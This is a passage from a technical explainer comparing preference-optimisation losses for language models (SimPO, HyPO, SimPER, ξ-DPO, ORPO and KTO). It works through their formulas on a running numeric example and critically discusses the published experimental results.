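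Normalisation does not guarantee short answers. SimPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's, depending on the model. Li and colleagues add a term to control length. On a similar Mistral model, this term cut the average length from 1,803 to 1,351 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.7% to 20.9%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 16.5% to 14.9%.

**The target margin.** $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response should lead the rejected one. Because the loss subtracts $\gamma$ after multiplying by $\beta$, the target gap between the average log-probabilities is $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5 here. At that gap, a typical token in the chosen response is about 1.65 times as probable as one in the rejected response. The loss is still 0.69 when a pair reaches the target, so training keeps widening the gap, but with decreasing force. For a tied pair, raising $\gamma$ from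 0 to 1 increases the gradient weight from 50% to 73% of its maximum.

Removing $\gamma$ lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for the same Mistral model, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for the publicly released instruction-tuned version. As $\gamma$ increased, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. Large values also lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses.

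*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) interprets $\gamma$ as a hidden reference model. Length-normalised DPO would be identical to SimPO if its reference model gave the chosen response an average log-probability per token $\gamma/\beta$ higher than the rejected response in every pair. In the example, the real reference model's averages are −2.25 for the chosen response and −1.15 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$, these give a target of −2.2, whereas SimPO's target is +1.

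This reading fits their finding that a fixed margin did not help DPO, which already has a target for each pair. They then blended the real and imaginary reference models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised length-normalised DPO's win rate from about 44% to 47% with GPT-4 as judge, but by only half a point with Llama-3-70B as judge.

### Why DPO and SimPO can disagree about a pair

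In the example, the pair has a positive margin under DPO but is misranked under SimPO. This disagreement depends on both differences between the methods.

| Preference margin for the example pair | Compared with the reference model | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Summed log-probabilities** | 7 (DPO) | 8 (CPO, first term) |
| **Average per token** | 0.25 (length-normalised DPO) | −0.85 (SimPO) |

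Under the reference model, the rejected response's average log-probability per token was 1.10 higher than the chosen response's. Training has reduced that gap by 0.25, and length-normalised DPO treats this reduction as a positive margin. SimPO uses only the current policy's log-probabilities, so its margin is still negative because the rejected response leads by 0.85.

Such disagreements are common. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs with a positive DPO margin, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. They call this a mismatch between training and generation, because only training uses the reference model.

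That argument is right that generation does not use the reference model, but how often a model writes a response depends on the sum of its log-probabilities, not the average. The policy in the example would write the chosen response far more often than the rejected one, even though SimPO counts the pair as misranked. Averages matter more directly when software ranks finished candidates of different lengths, as in beam search. The experiments on repetitive text are therefore better support for length normalisation than the claim that it matches generation.

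Meng and colleagues also added length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference model. This raised the win rate of their own fine-tuned Mistral model from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO's 21.5%, so removing the reference model contributed very little in that case. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the same change lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, far below SimPO's 32.1%. They attribute the difference to the datasets, because chosen responses tended to be longer than rejected ones in the first but similar in length in the second.

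### Arguments over keeping the reference model

Critics say the reference model is often wrong and grows stale. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often reference models favour the rejected response in UltraFeedback. Even a reference model trained with SimPO gave the rejected response a higher summed log-probability in about 45% of pairs. A stronger reference model therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

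*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that comparing the policy with its starting point becomes less relevant as the policy improves. This is less convincing as an objection to DPO's theory, because the fixed starting point is part of the objective. If a stale reference model does harm results in practice, developers can update it instead of removing it. One method that does this, TR-DPO, had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main settings, and beat SimPO in two of them. However, developers who update the reference model can no longer compute its log-probabilities once and reuse them.

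The argument for keeping the reference model is that it anchors the policy. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain existing knowledge.

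The learning rate can matter a great deal when nothing else restrains training. Meng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama model with SimPO at several rates and compared chat quality with accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% |
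| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% |

The best chat model had lost about a quarter of its mathematical accuracy. The learning rate made little difference on Google's Gemma 2 model, so the risk depends on the model. An SFT term like CPO's can serve as an anchor in place of the reference model. Adding one to SimPO on the Llama model raised accuracy on a separate mathematics test from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

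DPO's anchor to the reference model is also weak. Both responses in a pair can lose probability together, and in these experiments the instruction-tuned Llama model also became much worse at mathematics after DPO. SimPO also allows both probabilities to fall, because its loss doesn't change when both average log-probabilities shift by the same amount. The anchor is also less valuable when the starting model is poor. For the Mistral model that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, a smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from its starting point and improved the win rate.

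### HyPO: correcting the reference model's signal

Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the reference model only where it agrees with the label. As before, $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative:

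$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 units, and training has reduced the policy's preference for that response to 1 unit. DPO's margin is +2, which lowers the gradient weight to 0.12 even though the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. HyPO's margin is −1, which keeps the weight at 0.73. If the reference model favours the chosen response, as it does by 1 unit in the running example, HyPO and DPO are identical.

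The change deliberately abandons RLHF's optimum on the clipped pairs, because that optimum can leave a rejected response more probable than the chosen one. It also makes wrong labels more harmful, because when the reference model is right and the label is wrong, HyPO pushes harder towards the mistake than DPO would. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The same risk applies to a fully reference-free loss.

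In a direct test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with identical settings for both methods, the final policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly by summed log-probability after HyPO and 55.9% after DPO. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the training times differed by about 1%. The main results, again as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, show larger gains:

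| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned from base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned from base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Across these and other scores, Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO's average relative improvement is 41.2% over DPO and 15.1% over SimPO. But the version in the table modifies HyPO by using a reference model already trained with SimPO and by subtracting a fixed extra margin of 10 from every pair in the loss.

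Their ablation also tests clipping without these additions. Across four AlpacaEval 2 scores for the two Llama models, full HyPO averages 41.0%, HyPO without the additions about 36.8%, SimPO 36.5% and DPO 32.1%. Clipping alone accounts for roughly half of the gain over DPO and makes the method about as good as SimPO. Most of the remaining gain comes from the stronger reference model, which requires a complete SimPO run beforehand. These results are good evidence that a reference-based loss can match SimPO, but weaker evidence that clipping alone can beat it.

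### SimPER and ξ-DPO: fewer settings to tune

SimPO needs no reference model, but it adds a setting, $\gamma$, that interacts with $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ also changes the target $\gamma/\beta$, and the best values depend on the data. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to label their pairs, they raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3. A poor choice can greatly reduce the win rate. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs of similar quality, keeping $\beta$ at 2. Its win rate was 49% with $\gamma$ at 1 and 3% with $\gamma$ at 6.

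Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove both settings. They turn each average log-probability back into a typical token probability and subtract one from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right) + \exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

The example pair gives −0.12 + 0.29, a loss of about 0.16. The gradient weights each response's average log-probability by the corresponding probability, so the loss pushes less against a rejected response as that response becomes less probable. Xiao and colleagues report length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's on all four of their Mistral and Llama models. Putting a reference model back into the loss lowered most scores on other tasks, though it raised a few slightly. The loss has no hyperparameters, but developers still have to choose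 a learning rate.

ξ-DPO keeps one setting and derives it from the data. Fan and colleagues divide the gap between the two averages by the size of their sum, which cancels $\beta$ and keeps the result between −1 and 1. For the example pair this ratio is −0.85/3.35, or −0.25. The loss is the squared distance from a target ratio $\xi$, except that pairs already past the target have almost no effect. Without that exception, training would pull well-separated pairs back together, and in one test the win rate dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%.

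To set $\xi$, developers compute the ratio for every pair before training and take a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model labelled the pairs and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. Developers therefore judge how the pairs were labelled instead of searching over two settings. The resulting targets ranged from 0.28 to 0.9 across four datasets. Length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's and changed by about a point when the percentile moved within the recommended range.

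## ORPO: supervised fine-tuning with an odds-ratio penalty

CPO's loss includes a supervised term, but training still starts from a model that has been through SFT. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) starts from a pretrained model and combines SFT and preference optimisation in one stage. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a penalty that grows as the rejected response becomes more likely relative to the chosen one. The loss doesn't involve a reference model.

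### Why SFT also raises rejected responses

The idea came from the OPT-350M experiment, in which Hong and colleagues saw some rejected responses become more likely than the chosen ones during SFT. At each position, SFT lowers the probability of tokens other than the correct one only because the probabilities must sum to one, so it does not specifically penalise the tokens of a bad answer.

An older technique, unlikelihood training, adds a term $-\log(1-p)$ for each token that developers want to discourage, such as one that would repeat recent text. This requires a set of unwanted tokens for every context, whereas ORPO uses the rejected responses. Hong and colleagues argue that a weak penalty is enough, because SFT produces most of the desired change in the model.

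### The loss

ORPO turns a response's average log-probability back into a typical token probability, which Hong and colleagues call its likelihood:

$$P(y) = \exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

A likelihood of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a likelihood of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds is ORPO's implicit reward, so the preference margin is the log of the odds ratio. With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the two likelihoods, the loss for one pair is

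$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is the SFT loss averaged over tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the example pair:

| | Average log-probability | Likelihood | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −2.10 | 0.1225 | 0.140 | −1.97 |
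| Rejected response | −1.25 | 0.2865 | 0.402 | −0.91 |

The margin is −1.06 and the penalty is about 1.36. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss is 2.10 + 0.14, or about 2.24, and 94% of it comes from the SFT term.

ORPO does not multiply the margin by a coefficient, so its $\beta$ is effectively 1. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, can obscure this because it calls $\lambda$ "beta" and sets it to 0.1 by default.

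### The two factors in the gradient

The gradient of the penalty is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\underbrace{\left(1 + \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)^{-1}}_{\delta}\;\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1 - P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1 - P_l}\right)$$

The first factor, $\delta$, works like the weight in DPO's gradient. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds than the chosen one, 0.5 when their odds are equal, and close to 0 when the chosen response has much higher odds.

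The second factor raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push on whichever is more likely. This is because $1/(1-P)$ grows with the likelihood, from 1.01 at 0.01 to 10 at 0.9. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that the denominators amplify the gradient when a likelihood is low. Their printed gradient also lacks the minus sign.

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.74, and the penalty acts on the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with weights of 0.85 and 1.04, respectively. With the penalty scaled by $\lambda$ and the SFT term added, the loss raises the chosen average with a weight of 1.085 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.104. Since the rejected response is twice as long, each of its tokens is pushed about one-twentieth as hard as a chosen token. If the preference label were wrong, ORPO would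 mostly train the model to imitate the worse response.

### Odds ratio or probability ratio

A simpler penalty would use the log of the probability ratio, $\log(P_w/P_l)$, which is SimPO's preference margin. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too harshly in a model still learning the domain. To illustrate, they draw 50,000 pairs of likelihoods uniformly between 0 and 1. The log odds ratios spread more widely than the log probability ratios, with theoretical standard deviations of 2.57 and 1.41. The two likelihoods must therefore be further apart for the log probability ratio to reach the same margin.

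The algebra supports this:

$$\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)} = \log \frac{P_w}{P_l} + \log \frac{1 - P_l}{1 - P_w}$$

The two terms on the right always have the same sign, so the odds ratio gives a larger margin in absolute value than the probability ratio. If the chosen response has a likelihood of 0.5, a margin of 2 requires a rejected likelihood of 0.12 with the odds ratio and 0.07 with the probability ratio.

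But the spread also depends on how the ratio is scaled. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would give it the same standard deviation as the log odds ratio, and SimPO usually multiplies it by 2 or more. Hong and colleagues plotted the log probability ratio with multipliers of only 0.2 and 1.

Real likelihoods are not uniform either, and when the chosen and rejected likelihoods are both small, the extra term almost vanishes. For likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01, the log probability ratio is 0.693 and the log odds ratio is 0.703. In the example pair, where the chosen likelihood is 0.1225, a margin of 2 requires a rejected likelihood of 0.0185 if measured in log odds and 0.0166 if measured in log probabilities. If ORPO used whole-response probabilities instead of per-token averages, the two ratios would be practically identical.

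The gradient also shows that "milder" is only sometimes true. The last two columns give the weight with which each penalty pushes down the rejected response's average log-probability, before multiplying by $\lambda$:

| Chosen likelihood | Rejected likelihood | Probability ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1225 | 0.2865 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 0.2865 | 0.1225 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
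| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The odds ratio pushes harder when the model ranks the example pair wrongly. It is clearly milder only in the third row, where the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one and both likelihoods are high.

Zhao and colleagues connect the two ratios more directly by showing that ORPO's penalty is at most $-\log \sigma(\Delta/(1-P_l))$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the average log-probabilities. They also show that the gap between the penalty and this bound shrinks with the square of $\Delta$, so for small differences the penalty is nearly SimPO's loss with no target margin and a $\beta$ of $1/(1-P_l)$. This $\beta$ is 1.40 for the example pair and 1.01 when the rejected likelihood $P_l$ is 0.01.

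Hong and colleagues also trained a model on UltraFeedback once with each ratio, with all other settings the same. With the probability ratio, the rejected responses' average log-probability quickly fell below −4, a likelihood of about 0.018. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The result supports their claim about suppression in that setting, but they compared only log-probabilities, so it is not evidence that the odds ratio produced better text.

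### How ORPO relates to ASFT

Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ASFT*, uses the same log-odds but scores each response separately, so its preference term is pointwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \text{odds}(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\log \text{odds}(y_l)\big) = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$$

The simplification works because the logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. This leaves an SFT term for the chosen response and an unlikelihood term for the rejected one. The full ASFT loss adds another SFT term, as ORPO does.

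Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show that ORPO's penalty contains the same two terms. The logistic function of a log odds ratio is

$$\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_w) + \text{odds}(y_l)} = \frac{P_w(1 - P_l)}{P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)}$$

and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \log\big[P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\big]$$

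The quantity in brackets is the probability that exactly one of two independent coins lands heads, where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are their probabilities of heads. It cannot exceed one, so its logarithm is never positive and ASFT's term is an upper bound on ORPO's penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues also require the two likelihoods to sum to at most one, but the bound holds without that condition. For the example pair, ORPO's penalty is 2.10 + 0.34 − 1.08 = 1.36.

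Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's, but this is true only at the extreme where $P_w$ is 1 and $P_l$ is 0. Suppose training raises $P_w$ from 0.02 to 0.04 and $P_l$ from 0.01 to 0.03. Such a rise in the rejected response's likelihood is the side effect of SFT that ORPO was designed to counter. ASFT's term falls from 3.92 to 3.25, but ORPO's penalty rises from 0.40 to 0.56 because the rejected response has gained proportionally more.

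The identity also shows that the penalty already includes $-\log P_w$, so the full ORPO loss gives this term a weight of $1 + \lambda$. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suspected that the separate SFT term was redundant, and they got better results by running SFT as a separate, earlier stage.

But the last term of the identity cancels much of this extra likelihood term. If the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fell tenfold, from 0.02 and 0.01, ASFT's term would rise by 2.3 and ORPO's penalty by only 0.003. The penalty alone therefore does little to keep the chosen response likely, so a single-stage run relies on the SFT term for that.

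### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Hong and colleagues tested three values of $\lambda$ by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| $\lambda$ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Log-probability rises | Log-probability does not fall, and stays close to that of the chosen responses |
| 0.5 | Rises | Falls |
| 1.0 | Falls | Falls further |

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the value used for the best-known ORPO models, ORPO did not reverse the side effect that motivated it, which is that SFT also makes rejected responses more probable. With $\lambda$ at 1.0, the chosen responses became less probable, even though both parts of the loss push their probability up. The likely cause is that the two responses in a pair share many words and all of the model's parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. In OPT-350M, however, a $\lambda$ of 1.0 made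 the rejected responses less probable and left the chosen ones about as probable as after plain SFT.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, the Mistral model trained with $\lambda$ at 1.0 did worse than the one at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on roleplay, the humanities, and science and technology. *ORPO-Distill* (2025) nevertheless sets $\lambda$ to 1 to train a small model to favour correct reasoning traces over incorrect ones. The best weight may well be different for this task, because many UltraFeedback pairs differ in general quality or style rather than correctness.

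### The original experiments

In March 2024, Hong and colleagues reported results for three pretrained models fine-tuned with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. AlpacaEval 1 compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The scores are win rates without length control.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
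| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr-β (Mistral-7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

These scores showed that one training stage on about 61,000 pairs could produce a chat model that was competitive for its time. They are much weaker evidence about the ORPO objective, because the Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr scores came from a public leaderboard and those models were trained on other data. Meta trained Llama-2 Chat with RLHF, while Zephyr had SFT on a separate set of conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback. On the uncleaned data, ORPO led Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.34 points, about a third of the standard error, and Zephyr-β was ahead on AlpacaEval 1.

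The Phi-2 comparison used the same base model and dataset for each method, but different amounts of training. SFT ran for one epoch, or pass through the data, and DPO for up to three more. ORPO ran for up to ten epochs, with the best checkpoint chosen by evaluation loss. Because ORPO's loss is mostly the SFT loss, some of its advantage may have come from more fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A longer run of plain SFT would have tested this.

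The DPO baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Hong and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at 0.000005, five times the highest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried for DPO. With Llama-2, Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the text produced by either SFT or SFT followed by DPO. They took this as support for ORPO, but failed training is at least as plausible an explanation.

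They ran more controlled comparisons on OPT models of three sizes, using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses. The table shows how often the reward model scored ORPO's response higher.

| Dataset and model | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
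| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison. It did worse than DPO with the smallest model, about the same with the middle one and better with the largest. The methods again differed in training length and settings. PPO was also at a disadvantage because it was trained with a 350-million-parameter reward model, while the results were scored with a larger one.

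Hong and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were by sampling five for each of 160 prompts. With Phi-2, answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after DPO (average similarity 0.89 against 0.80), while answers to different prompts were less alike (0.52 against 0.60).

ORPO needs two forward passes for each pair, one per response, whereas DPO needs four if it runs the reference model during training. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ORPO uses about a quarter less computation per pair. A full ten-epoch ORPO run would still take about twice as much computation as one epoch of SFT and three of DPO combined.

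## KTO: labelling each response as desirable or undesirable

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses the same implicit reward as DPO but learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. To train on preference pairs, developers label each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable, so *n* pairs become 2*n* separate examples.

### A reference point from prospect theory

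The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people judge uncertain outcomes such as gambles. People tend to see an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and a change of the same size matters less to them the further it is from that point. For example, winning £20 instead of £10 feels like a bigger improvement than winning £1,020 instead of £1,010. People are also loss-averse, meaning they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

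KTO applies this idea to a response's implicit reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO does too, using the rejected response's implicit reward as the reference point for the chosen one. KTO instead compares each response with the average implicit reward of everything the policy might write. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles, so prospect theory motivated the loss but isn't evidence that it works.

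### The loss and its two weights

With $h_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward, as in DPO, and $z_0$ for the reference point, KTO gives each response a value:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

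Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. In the example pair, the implicit rewards are +3 and −4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $z_0$ at 1 and both weights at 1, the losses are

$$1 - \sigma(0.1 \times 2) \approx 0.45, \qquad 1 - \sigma(0.1 \times 5) \approx 0.38$$

With these weights, a response exactly at $z_0$ has a loss of 0.5 whatever its label, and no loss can exceed 1.

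Some later papers add a logarithm to the loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lists KTO with $-\log \sigma$ in place of $1 - \sigma$. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also uses a log-sigmoid, to make models unlearn text, but calls it a modified variant. The logarithm would change the two losses to 0.60 and 0.47 and, more importantly, remove the property that KTO's argument about noise depends on.

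The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can make the loss asymmetric, but both are 1 by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains KTO as giving a thumbs-down a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, which is not true at the default setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues in fact recommend leaning slightly the other way, with

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ goes up to between 10 and 15. They suggest that the reverse may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

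### Estimating the reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it would require sampling new responses, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of $m$ examples and matches each prompt with the next example's response, with the last prompt taking the first response:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

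If four mismatched pairs had log-ratios of 2.5, −1, 3 and −0.5, the estimate would be 1, and all the examples in the batch would share it. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use the correctly matched responses for this estimate because people often selected those for being especially good or bad, which makes their implicit rewards unusually large.

The estimate is crude because a mismatched response answers a different question and differs greatly from what the policy would write. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias and argue that people's own reference points are biased too, towards whatever they have judged recently. The analogy is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect better training. If the model has already undergone SFT on the same desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and developers can save a forward pass by fixing it at zero.

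Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. It therefore only determines which responses have the most influence on the next update, whereas the KL term in RLHF penalises drift directly.

### Does KTO ignore mislabelled examples?

Write $d$ for a response's distance from the reference point, $h_\theta(y) - z_0$. The gradient raises the log-probability of a desirable response, or lowers that of an undesirable one, with weight

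$$\lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta d)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta d)\big)$$

This weight is largest at $z_0$ and decreases on both sides. The table compares it with the weight under a log-sigmoid for a desirable response with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Distance from $z_0$ | KTO loss | KTO gradient weight | Log-sigmoid gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.99 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| −30 | 0.95 | 0.0045 | 0.095 |
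| −10 | 0.73 | 0.0197 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.0197 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |

Both losses have almost no gradient once a desirable response is well above $z_0$. When a response labelled desirable is far below $z_0$, the log-sigmoid's gradient is at its largest, whereas KTO's is close to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this can be useful because such a response may be mislabelled, in which case KTO avoids fitting to noise.

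The response may instead be correctly labelled but hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may underfit complex data as a result, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs. But the loss distinguishes examples only by distance, so a lower $\beta$ also restores weight to mislabelled ones. At a distance of −30, an example has 18% of the maximum weight when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 98% when $\beta$ is 0.01.

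The protection is also absent at the start of training, when every implicit reward and $z_0$ are zero, so a wrong label has the same full weight as a right one. An example loses influence only after training on other examples has moved the policy away from its label. KTO can therefore discount a wrong label that contradicts a pattern in the rest of the data, but it will also discount a correct label that is an exception to the pattern. If most long answers in a dataset are undesirable, a good long answer may lose influence along with the mislabelled ones. KTO would not discount systematic errors in this way, because the policy would learn them.

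Ethayarajh and colleagues add a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model's odds of B over A are higher than that, the DPO policy still produces B more often. A KTO update always raises the probability of A relative to B, provided the two weights are equal, $z_0$ is held fixed and these are the only possible responses.

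The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update. DPO's first update would also favour A, but DPO stops at the RLHF optimum for these preferences. Under the theorem's assumptions, KTO's loss keeps falling until A has all the probability, even if only 51% of labellers preferred it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

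Experiments give the noise argument some indirect support. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' ablation, replacing the sigmoid with a log-sigmoid cut accuracy on school mathematics from 53.5% to 42.5%. But the change also doubles the gradient at $z_0$, so the drop may have had nothing to do with noisy labels. *SeaPO* (2025) reports that KTO was more robust than DPO to randomly selected rejected responses, many of which may have been correct. Fading gradients do not obviously explain this result either, since two equally good responses need not end up far from $z_0$. These results do not prove that KTO tolerates a given rate of wrong labels.

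### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues released KTO in February 2024. They trained Pythia and Llama models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the responses that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the 7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, but the difference was significant only for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers and often invented whole conversations, so KTO's lead on the Llama models partly reflects DPO's dependence on SFT.

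They also trained one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had already been through SFT, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The first three columns give scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and question answering in several languages (TyDi QA). The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mathematics | Reasoning | Multilingual questions | AlpacaEval 2 |
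|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
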